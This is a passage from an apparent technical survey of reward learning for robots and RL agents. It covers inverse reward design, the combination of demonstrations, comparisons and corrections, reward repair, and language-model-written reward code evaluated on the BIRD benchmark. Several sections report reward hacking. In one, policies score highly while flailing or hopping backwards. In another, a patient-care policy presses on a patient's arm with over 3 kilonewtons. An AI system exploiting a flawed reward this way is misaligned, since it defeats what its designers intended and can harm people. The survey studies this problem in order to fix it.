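The most doubtful assumption is that different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one lava-filled outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. In a weighted sum, a single weight covers lava in every outcome, and ten weights stored at ordinary computer precision take up only 320 bits. The researchers also prove a version that sorts outcomes into groups with identical rewards, which lets the agent generalise within a group but not between groups. The bound is a serious obstacle if human preferences are this irregular, but much less of one if a modest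 number of features captures them.

Inverse reward design also relaxes the assumption about the environment. The proxy depends on both the true reward and the training environment. If the designer chose a training environment because it resembles the one where the robot will work, the proxy already mostly covers outcomes the robot can probably reach, so fewer contingencies need attention.

Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to limit the agent's capabilities, for example by keeping it close to a base policy. They prove that under a mild condition, for any positive number of bits, some proxy and some strength of this limit do better than the uninformed policy. The second is to keep updating the reward while the agent acts, using feedback, questions to the designer and whatever the agent learns from the environment. Their theorem covers only a reward fixed in advance,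 so it does not rule out this second remedy, but they leave open when updating would be enough.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the rewards the robot considers. If none of them is close to the true reward, the robot can become confident in a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of terrain encoded only as colours shows how this could happen.

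Suppose the robot sees each cell as amounts of red, green and blue, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of the three. Grass is pure green, the target is yellow (equal parts red and green), and lava is pure red. The owner wants the robot to avoid grass and reach the target. Any weighted sum that fits has a negative weight for green and a positive weight of greater magnitude for red. With −3 for green and +13 for red, grass is worth −3, the target is worth 10, and lava, which the robot has never seen, is worth 13.

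Planning for the worst case would not help, because every weighting that fits the training behaviour ranks lava above the target. The robot also would not detect the error, because its candidate weightings explain the designer's choice well. The same thing happened in Mindermann and colleagues' simulations when the robot wrongly assumed a linear reward.

A richer set of candidates can restore the uncertainty. If the robot also considers a feature for red and green appearing together, it can explain why yellow is good without concluding that red is. The weight of pure red is then unknown, so a cautious robot has a reason to avoid the lava. But the robot also has more weights to learn and more unfamiliar things to avoid. It needs the right extra feature to be available already, or a designer who notices the bad behaviour and adds it.

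### Separating wants from mistakes

The designer model may also be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a robot could learn both what people want and how they make mistakes. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which includes all the person's biases and turns the reward into behaviour, and the robot sees only this behaviour.

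Any reward can explain a person's observed behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner, because we can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Observing the person in more environments does not remove the problem. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

One might expect simplicity to rule out such strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and argue that the simplest explanations include absurd ones:

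- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and all these rewards have the opposite sign.

A short program can build each of these explanations from the behaviour alone, while a realistic account of human biases needs a longer program. The sensible explanation can also be reversed, at about the same length, so that the person wants the exact opposite and plans against their own wants. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and one could invent a language that favours the right answer.

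Inverse reward design has the same ambiguity because only the product of β and the true weights matters. A designer with weights w and reliability β is indistinguishable from one who has weights −w and reliability −β and deliberately picks bad proxies. When the robot concludes that its owner dislikes grass, it assumes that β is positive.

That assumption is easy to accept, since people rarely write rewards to get the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that a robot needs some of them but cannot learn them from observation alone. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions.

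More realistic errors in the designer model are harder to dismiss. Suppose an owner has a true grass weight of −0.5 and writes rewards for ten maps. Each map, like the lawn map, has one route through 6 dirt cells and another through 2 dirt cells and 2 grass cells. For each map, the owner chooses between a proxy that leads the robot around the grass and one that leads it across. The robot initially considers grass weights of −0.5 and −3 equally likely and assumes a β of 1, so it expects an owner with a weight of −0.5 to choose the grass-avoiding proxy by mistake about 5 percent of the time.

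If a habit leads the owner to make this mistake on four maps out of ten, the robot still favours the right weight, with a probability of 69 percent. If the owner makes it on six maps, the robot favours the wrong weight by about 10,000 to one. At that rate, more evidence makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer. The experts' results in Hungry Thirsty suggest that error rates this high are plausible.

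Marklund and colleagues (2025) give a general example of how a wrong model of people can distort a reward. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may consider what is likely to happen next. The usual learning method assumes that they only add up the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data this method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. In the depot example, the robot would then load forever whenever a delivery is worth more than about 1.01 points.

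Extending the designer model to cover people's systematic errors, as Booth and colleagues suggest, would reduce this risk, but it would still require assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes when nobody knows the true reward.

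## Combining a written reward with demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

Besides writing a reward, people give a robot evidence about what they want when they show it how to do a task, pick the better of two attempts, push its arm away from a vase or switch it off. If a designer habitually writes misleading rewards, this other evidence may reveal the mistake. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes all these kinds of feedback with a single formula, so that a robot can combine them.

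### Options and the behaviour they stand for

In their account, every piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options. A reward can score a trajectory but not a push or the press of a button, so a grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. The person then chooses better options exponentially more often, as in the designer model:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

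Here c is the option the person chose, r is a possible true reward, and the sum runs over all the options c′. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
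| Correction | Every possible push | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
| Written reward | Every proxy the designer could have written | What a robot following that proxy does in training |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | Past human behaviour that would have led to it |

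The row for written rewards corresponds to inverse reward design. The last row covers evidence that people give unintentionally. If a carpet is spotless even though crossing it would be a short cut, people have probably been walking round it, and the robot can infer that it should too.

The robot often has to guess which options the person had. If a locked gate that the robot can't see blocked the way across the lawn, the owner's detour along the dirt is no evidence about grass. Jeon and colleagues warn that such wrong guesses can make the inferred reward worse. Comparisons avoid this risk because the robot presents both options, as it does in a query that offers only a few rewards.

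They also relate β to how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. The choice formula is the maximum-entropy description of a person who settles for good-enough options with a given average shortfall, and each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. For the delivery robot's two routes, worth 2 and −1, a person with a β of 1 loses 0.14 points on average, and a person with a β of 0.1 loses 1.28.

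### Paths around a rug

Jeon and colleagues compare the kinds of feedback in a grid world with a rug. The reward has three weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. To keep the example simple, they assume the person never makes mistakes. Each piece of feedback then rules out any combination of weights under which another option would have been better.

Suppose the person sees two paths to the goal, one across the rug and one around it, and picks the one around it. This choice rules out the half of all possible weights for which walking on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there.

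A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more possible rewards, because the person could have chosen any path. The person passed over paths that never reach the goal and paths that graze the rug and dirty it, so the robot also learns that the goal is good and dirt is bad. The robot learns much the same about the rug from a push, but nothing about the goal, because the push bends the path without moving its ends.

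If the designer never makes mistakes and could have written any weights, a written reward rules out exactly the same possible true weights as a demonstration of the path it produces in training. This is because, whatever the true reward is, the designer could have written it and obtained its best path. If the designer could choose from only a few preset rewards, the choice rules out less because there were fewer alternatives.

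### One posterior from several kinds of feedback

If the pieces of feedback are independent once we know the true reward, their likelihoods multiply:

P(c₁ … cₙ | r) = Πᵢ [ exp(βᵢ × r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ × r(ψᵢ(c′))) ]

Each piece of feedback has its own options, grounding function and β. Ratner and colleagues' formula for several written rewards is the special case in which every piece is a proxy reward.

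The reward the owner wrote for the lawn map left the robot unsure whether lava was harmless or carried a penalty of 8 points. Instead of writing another reward for the lava map, the owner could choose between its two routes, picking the one with 6 dirt cells over the one with 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell. With a β of 1, this choice raises the probability of the right weights from 47 to 93 percent, exactly as the second written reward did. The results match because two of the four possible proxies led to each route, so writing a proxy for that map amounted to choosing a route.

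The values of β determine how much each source counts. If the robot gave the comparison a β of 0.1, the probability of the right weights would rise to only 57 percent.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of feedback narrows the possible rewards further than either source alone if each rules out rewards that the other allows. But they find that most sources leave similar ambiguity when the environment stays the same, so a second source may add little. They suggest collecting data in several environments instead.

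The product is hard to compute in large environments, and many systems avoid it. Some train a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and then merge the models, which requires matching their scales. Others add up one training loss for each kind, with weights set by hand. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead train one neural network to estimate a shared reward and its uncertainty from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood. For an emergency stop, the chance that the person intervenes grows with the total amount by which the robot's recent actions have fallen short of the best ones.

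In their tests, the joint estimates were better than those from any single kind of feedback, and the resulting policies coped better with changes to the environment. Nobody has to balance the losses by hand, although parameters such as β still affect how much each kind of feedback counts. The four kinds did not include written rewards. The method accepts any feedback with a known likelihood, but adding written rewards would bring back the main computational difficulty of inverse reward design.

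### A written reward, an improvement and a comparison

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the combination with a simulated robot arm that moves near a person and a table. The reward has three weights, for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the person. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and the robot considers 1,371 possible sets of weights.

1. The designer writes equal weights of 0.55, which produce the right movement in two training environments. Many other combinations do so too, but some of them bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two test environments.
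2. The robot shows an inefficient movement that stays close to the table, and the person improves it. This removes combinations that give up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table.
3. The robot shows two more movements, and the person prefers the more efficient one.

All the remaining combinations produce the right movement in all four environments. The written reward removed a large share of the combinations at the start, but it could not have determined the right movement in the test environments on its own.

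This is an illustration, not a test with users. The researchers chose the questions and worked out the answers from known true weights. They also assumed every answer was correct, so a single mistaken improvement could have permanently ruled out the true weights.

### Which feedback to request first

A robot that can use several kinds of feedback can also choose which to ask for. Jeon and colleagues tested this with demonstrations and comparisons in eight grid worlds of 25 × 25 coloured cells. The robot asked questions in four of the worlds, and they measured regret in the other four. They averaged the results over 50 true rewards, with ten questions for each.

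Demonstrations were more useful at first, but their benefit soon levelled off. Comparisons narrowed the possible rewards more slowly but eventually gave a more precise estimate, probably because, as with the flight-shopping assistant, they can also reveal how a person ranks options other than the best one. A robot that could ask for either did well at both stages, mostly by starting with demonstrations and moving on to comparisons.

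The rule for choosing slightly favoured demonstrations, because it scored a demonstration by its average result but a comparison by its least informative answer. However, the robots that used only one kind of feedback showed the same pattern. The experiment did not include written rewards, but they probably also belong at the start, as in the example with the arm, because a written reward carries much the same information as a demonstration.

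The best kind of feedback also depends on the task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Descriptive feedback usually worked best, but demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer.

Descriptive feedback here is a score for a group of similar situations and actions, so it closely resembles writing a reward piece by piece. The scores in the simulation were averages of the true reward. People may not be able to supply such numbers, since many of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study made mistakes with only four. The result suggests that scoring situations directly would be very informative if people could do it accurately.

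The type of feedback a person chooses can also be evidence of what they want. If someone hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot, its planned movement was probably too far off for a small correction to fix. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type a meta-choice and model it with the same formula.

### When the sources disagree

Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Perhaps she only says it to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. Either way, at least one of the robot's models of her is wrong, and the robot doesn't know which.

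Their flight example shows what multiplication does in such a case. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The robot turns her statement into one reward and her purchases into another. The last column adds a compromise between the two.

| Flight | What she says (−1 per dollar, −9 per hour) | What she has bought (−9 per dollar, −1 per hour) | Compromise (−5 each) |
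|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

Suppose the robot treats her words as a choice of the $9 flight and her history as a choice of the $1 flight, with a β of 1 for both. If the compromise were her true reward, she would make this pair of choices about once in 11 trillion times. The pair is far less likely under the other two rewards. After rescaling, the robot is practically certain that the compromise is her true reward and books the $2 flight without asking, even though all three rewards explain the evidence very poorly.

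Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, works with the behaviour that the two rewards produce. To generate one possible true reward, the robot:

1. picks a random share between 0 and 1
2. simulates a set of trajectories, taking this share from an agent that follows one reward and the rest from an agent that follows the other
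3. runs inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if one person had demonstrated all of it.

Repeating this gives a range of rewards whose behaviour lies between that of the two originals. Where both originals lead to the same behaviour, such as using soap to wash the dishes, every reward in the range does too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that following any of these rewards earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals, though this guarantees little if both originals are bad.

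For the flights, the method would keep both the $1 and the $9 flight as candidates, which gives the robot a reason to ask Alice. But no mixture of these two flights amounts to the $2 flight, so the method leaves out the compromise she may want. A variant, MIRD-IF, also considers rewards that take one weight from each source. One such reward gives −1 to both dollars and hours, which makes the $2 flight the best.

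The researchers compared seven ways of combining rewards in a small cooking world. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it cannot undo any step. Their planner avoids actions that would stop the robot from pursuing a plausible reward later. One reward strongly favoured cake and the other toast, while both mildly favoured pasta. The robot made dough with the basic method, which kept cake and toast possible but gave up pasta, whereas it left the flour alone with the variant.

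The better choice depends on how the rewards went wrong. If one reward is right, making dough is useful progress. If each reward overrates the dish it ranks highest, Alice may want pasta. A broader spread of rewards is more likely to include the true one, but it gives the robot less guidance on how to act.

In another test, both rewards favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. A standard Bayesian calculation that treated the written weights as noisy measurements of the true ones was too cautious. It left a 22 percent chance that Alice disliked cake, so the robot did not make one. With the new methods, the robot made the cake. But when the sources disagreed, the robot using these methods sometimes did nothing because inverse reinforcement learning had given dough a negative weight.

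The methods also take a lot of computation, because each sampled reward requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested them only in this toy world, where the robot had an exact model of how everything worked.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead assumes that each source of comparisons judges by its own distorted version of the true reward. It also assumes a limit on how far a source's answer probabilities stray from the ideal ones, added up over all comparisons. A source that is off by 10 percentage points every time would use up a limit of 5 after 50 comparisons, so the assumption fits occasional lapses better than a lasting bias.

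### Repairing a written reward with preferences

A robot can keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it, instead of inferring a new reward from all the evidence. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, did this in simulated walking and manipulation tasks and on a real robot arm. In the manipulation tasks, a program that knew the true reward answered 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. Agents learned much faster than they did with a reward learned from scratch.

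Keeping the original reward fixed also made training more stable. In one task, Cao and colleagues started from a reward learned from demonstrations. When they retrained that reward on comparisons, the agent's success rate stalled at 20 percent, but when they kept it fixed and added a correction, the rate reached 100 percent.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the idea to written rewards that lead to very bad behaviour. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also needs a reference policy, such as an existing set of rules or an imitation of a few human examples. Each round has four steps:

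1. Train a policy on the current reward, which is the written reward in the first round.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare each trajectory from one policy with each trajectory from the other.
4. Fit a correction to all the answers so far and add it to the written reward.

The fitting step minimises this loss, where g is the total correction to a trajectory:

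loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of (g(A)² + g(B)²) + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)²

The preference loss is small when the corrected reward agrees with the person. For pairs that the written reward ranked correctly, the next term penalizes any change to either trajectory's reward. For pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly, the last term penalizes changes to the reward of the trajectory the person preferred. The correction therefore mostly lowers the reward of the trajectory the person rejected. This is well suited to correcting reward hacking, which usually exploits something that the written reward overrates. Both penalties weaken as the person gives more answers.

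An example with four delivery routes, adapted from one in the paper, shows where this works and where it can fail.

| Route | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 10 | −5 |
| Along the dirt | 6 | 7 |
| Across the grass (reference policy) | 4 | 2 |
| Over the bridge | 3 | 9 |

The robot first takes the lava route. The owner prefers the grass route, so the correction pushes the lava's reward below 4. After this single question, the robot switches to the dirt route. The owner prefers dirt to grass, which agrees with the written reward, so the correction stops changing. The robot never tries the bridge, the best route, because the written reward underrates it. The paper describes a version that explores more widely, but the main experiments did not use it.

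Those experiments used four of the environments from Laidlaw and colleagues' study, with a harder layout for the tomato environment. A program generated the answers from the true reward, with some random mistakes.

| Environment | Flaw in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Glucose control | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | 1,521 |
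| Traffic | Rewards average speed | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much better behaviour than rewards learned from scratch in every environment except traffic, where the two did about equally well. The researchers then ran the comparison nine times in each environment. In the three environments other than traffic, repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round, and no alternative was significantly better than repair after the first round of questions. The repaired rewards also led to better behaviour than the reference policy's in all four environments.

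Learning from scratch was unstable as well as slower. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, one learned reward function gave the agent a reward whenever it entered a cell with a tomato, so the agent stayed in a single cell. The function rewarded a means as if it were the end, much as in the example of the robot that loads parcels forever.

Cao and colleagues' method did badly in the tomato task for a different reason. Its queries cover only trajectories from the current policy, and an agent that follows the written reward heads straight for the sprinkler, passing three tomatoes on the way. The agent learned from the answers to value those three tomatoes and never explored the rest of the garden. The reference policy waters only three of the nine tomatoes, but comparing the agent's behaviour with it was enough to show that the sprinkler was worthless.

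The reference policy does not have to be good, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well. The written reward matters more. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in the tomato task, repair no longer came close to the best possible behaviour. So even a badly flawed written reward contained information that the comparisons alone did not quickly provide.

The number of questions is a serious obstacle to using the method with people. The researchers say that collecting so many answers from experts would have cost too much. The 6,241 comparisons in each pandemic round involve only 158 different trajectories, so asking people to rank or rate these might be cheaper, but the researchers did not test this. Performance in the tomato task also declined when the simulated person answered correctly 75 percent of the time instead of 90.

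The method also has to train a policy on the flawed reward before anyone can correct it, so the early rounds should run in a simulator. Even a repaired reward can have flaws that appear only later. In the glucose simulation, the patient's treatment eventually got worse when the policy was trained on the repaired reward for much longer than it had been during the repair.

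## Reward code written by language models: Eureka and the BIRD benchmark

Since 2023, many researchers have used language models to write rewards. A person describes the task in a sentence or two, and the model turns the description into a short program that calculates the reward. The system then automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues' experts did by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses a common benchmark, BIRD, to compare the methods that followed.

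Most of these methods repeat five steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and some information about the simulator, often its source code, and writes several candidate rewards.
2. A program checks the candidates, mainly for coding errors.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each candidate that passes.
4. The system measures how well each policy does.
5. It keeps the best candidate, or several, and sends the language model a report on them, which the model uses to write the next batch.

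If the simulator comes with its own reward, the system hides it from the language model. The BIRD team calls this built-in reward the reference reward.

### One round on the button-press task

The BIRD team shows one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks, and each trained a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89 percent of test episodes and the worst in none.

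Eureka kept the reward that produced the best policy and discarded the other seven. It then gave the language model a report on how the value of each part of that reward, such as the parts for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred, had changed during training. The model used this report to write a revised reward.

All eight rewards came from the same model and the same description, so the description left much of the reward unspecified. The success rates don't show whether the worst reward encouraged the wrong behaviour or described the task correctly but gave the arm too little guidance to learn it in a million steps.

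### Eureka's original results

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 16 rewards per round for five rounds, and repeated the search five times, for a total of 400 rewards per task. They tested 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, from four-legged walkers to pairs of hands. They compared GPT-4's rewards with the original rewards, written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

In the headline result, Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83 percent of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. The 83 percent seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka equalled or beat the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83 percent. The comparison did not otherwise favour Eureka, since it used training settings that worked well with the human rewards.

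When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the overall task score, without the report on each part of the reward, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 percent. They say they included the report because you can't tell from a single score why a reward failed, and because, as Booth and colleagues found, the same reward can work with one learning algorithm and fail with another.

Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively but still led to much better scores. Ma and colleagues see these as new ideas about reward design.

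Eureka selects rewards using a task score that somebody has to supply, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this score may not fully match what people want. They tried replacing it with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting policy ran a bit slower than the one from the original search, but it had a safer and more stable gait, which the task score did not measure. Most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two policies preferred the slower one.

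### Fourteen methods in one framework

Later methods changed nearly every step of the loop, but each team used its own models, tasks and training settings. BIRD reduces each method to a list of settings for shared code. It covers 14 methods, including a simplified version of the exhaustive search that Singh and colleagues used in 2009.

The team compared six of these methods on 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other methods had surprisingly similar results. Later rounds brought smaller improvements, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the reward's weights and left its structure unchanged.

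The team then switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging candidates by whether the policy completes the task
- letting the language model see four turns of earlier work.

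Adding tips on reward writing, keeping a larger population of rewards, and showing the model the simulator's source code did not clearly help. With 30 choices to test, one of the four successes could easily be due to chance.

### Who picks the winner

Supervised methods, such as Eureka, rank candidates by a score that comes with the benchmark. Unsupervised methods never see this score during the search, so their setting is closer to that of a person with a new task, for which no score exists.

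The unsupervised method in the comparison was *RDA* (Reward Design Agent, 2026). It uses a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with one part for each. After training, it uses frames from each policy's run to rate how well the robot did on every subtask.

The BIRD team tried to improve this method by testing 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The resulting method, ERA-U, makes five changes. The language model describes its plan before writing the code, and the system tests each policy at its best point in training. The judge gives finer-grained scores and rates each policy twice, and it receives numerical data as well as pictures. A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better. On the four tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 21 percentage points higher than the original method's.

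ERA-S uses the same method, except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of the judge's ratings. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and they kept these places when the team left out the tasks used in development. The supervised ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, but ERA-U's lead over REvolve seems to have been within the margin of error.

ERA-U does not use the benchmark score during a search, but the researchers chose its settings based on task success. Someone without a benchmark could use ERA-U with those settings, but could not have chosen them this way.

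### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies to check whether policies with high scores behaved as intended. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
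|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple movement) | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (caring for a patient) | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different explanations. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, so the benchmark's score may well have been right and the raters wrong. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much stricter than the benchmark because the reference reward gives credit for upright, forward-moving behaviour that they didn't consider walking or crawling. Only the HumanoidBench result is good evidence that the score misses something people want.

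Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs as they moved. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the BIRD team wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The flaw is therefore in the reference reward, which people wrote, and the automated search exploited it.

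A more worrying case comes from an Assistax task in which a robot scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did badly on Assistax's separate reward for patients' preferences, but the search did not use that reward.

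The ratings have limits. Both raters knew the purpose of the study, though not which method had produced each clip. On the few clips that both rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion (24 clips) but only 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). Still, few people would say that a robot hopping backwards is walking naturally.

On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. An unsupervised method that uses a model as the judge may therefore get less useful guidance as its policies improve.

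Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, call the mismatch between requested and learned behaviour the behavioural gap. In their example, a four-legged robot that should trot instead pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. It still earns a high reward for forward motion, so the training statistics look fine. Their system has a video model describe what each policy does and keeps a record of every reward so the search can return to an earlier one.

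People preferred ROOT's policies to those of other methods in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would be a tie. The video model rated ROOT's policies 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. But on the trotting task, its ratings were nearly the same, 4.67 for ROOT and 4.61 for that earlier method, even though ROOT scored 86.8 percent and the earlier method 9.8 percent on a measure that combines speed, foot coordination, smoothness and staying upright.

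### What generated code is evidence of

Inverse reward design can infer what a designer wants from the reward they wrote because they could have written a different one. An owner who uses a language model doesn't choose the reward code this way. They write a description, the model writes the code, and the code to keep is chosen by score or by a judge.

Let d be the description, c the final code and w the owner's true reward. If the owner's wishes affect the code only through the description, then:

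P(w | d, c) = P(w | d)

Once the robot knows the owner's description, the code adds no evidence about this particular owner. If the robot has only the code, it can still learn something about the owner by working out what they probably asked for.

Using the ordinary designer model here can make a robot far too confident. In the earlier three-reward example, a single written reward favoured a strong dislike of grass over a mild one by about ten to one. Suppose a language model writes eight rewards from the owner's one-sentence description, and all eight lead the robot around the grass. A robot that counted them as eight separate choices by the owner would put the odds at more than 100 million to one.

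The code can still be useful as a source of general knowledge. A language model might add a penalty for hitting people even if the owner never mentioned people, because nearly everyone would want one. Such a penalty belongs in the robot's prior as a guess about what people usually want.

Like Singh and colleagues, the BIRD team looks for the reward that leads to the highest score after training. Generated code can therefore be odd for the same reason as the best reward in the experiment with the boxes. When it is, its details reflect the learning algorithm more than what anyone wants.

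BIRD has some direct evidence that the search improved the policies without bringing the code any closer to the reward that people had written. The team measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, three of the four methods tested stayed at about 0.2 and the other at about 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference did not lead to higher scores.

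The score may be a better starting point than the code for inferring what people meant. A person wrote the score with certain behaviour in mind, so it is a proxy reward in the original sense. HumanoidBench's designers probably imagined robots that already moved roughly like people, and among such robots, faster and more upright movement is usually better walking. A robot that accounted for this assumption would have less reason to infer that the designers wanted it to hop backwards.

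The loop also gains evidence about the owner whenever the owner takes part. If the owner watches the eight button-press policies and picks one, that choice answers a query like those in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. With eight known options, the answer can provide up to three bits of information. REvolve originally used people's preferences between videos, but the BIRD comparison replaced these with an automatic score.

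A designer model for generated code would need to describe how people with different wishes phrase their requests, how the language model responds, and how the system selects from the code it generates. The language model is easier to study than a human designer, because a robot can change a request slightly and see what code comes back. But predicting which code the system will select takes a lot of compute. With BIRD's settings, it would take 40 training runs for each request.

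### Uncertainty about generated rewards

Little research has taken this step. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 track uncertainty about generated rewards, but mostly about which code will train a good policy.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, have a language model write many rewards for one task and count how often each component appears:

uncertainty = 1 − share of samples that contain the component

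A component found in 12 of 16 samples has an uncertainty of 0.25. These shares measure how consistently the model includes a component, not the probability that the person wants it. If all 16 samples leave out lava, there is no lava component to which an uncertainty could be assigned. The system skips duplicates, puts more effort into tuning the unusual rewards and returns the single best one. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses uncertainty to decide which parts of the code to refine.

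In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat generated rewards as hypotheses about which rewards are useful for training. They copy a partly trained policy, train each copy briefly with a different reward and compare the results on the same task measure. Early in training, these rankings were unreliable. In a cabinet-opening task with a set of structured rewards, starting with an easier reward and switching later raised average peak success from 21.5 to 38.9 percent. The best reward code can therefore depend on how far training has progressed, another factor unrelated to what the owner wants.

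Other methods do infer what a person wants, but from demonstrations. *GRACE* (2025) has language models write and improve reward programs to fit an expert's behaviour. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to a posterior, since it keeps a weighted pool of programs that might explain a demonstration. A vision-language model serves as the prior by suggesting the programs, and their weights depend on how well they account for what the person did.

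Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divide the work similarly. In their method, a language model writes the features, and answers to comparisons determine the weights. One version considers all the weights that still fit the answers and selects questions about outcomes that those weights would rank differently.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested how well reward code written from a person's description captures what that person intended. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure the code's agreement with the true reward. For a diabetes task in which health mattered most, code scored 0.16 when written without a description of the goals, 0.27 with a realistic description, and 0.21 with a very detailed one based on the true reward's code. These differences are well within the noise. For some other goals, such as maximising average traffic speed, a detailed description worked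 almost perfectly.

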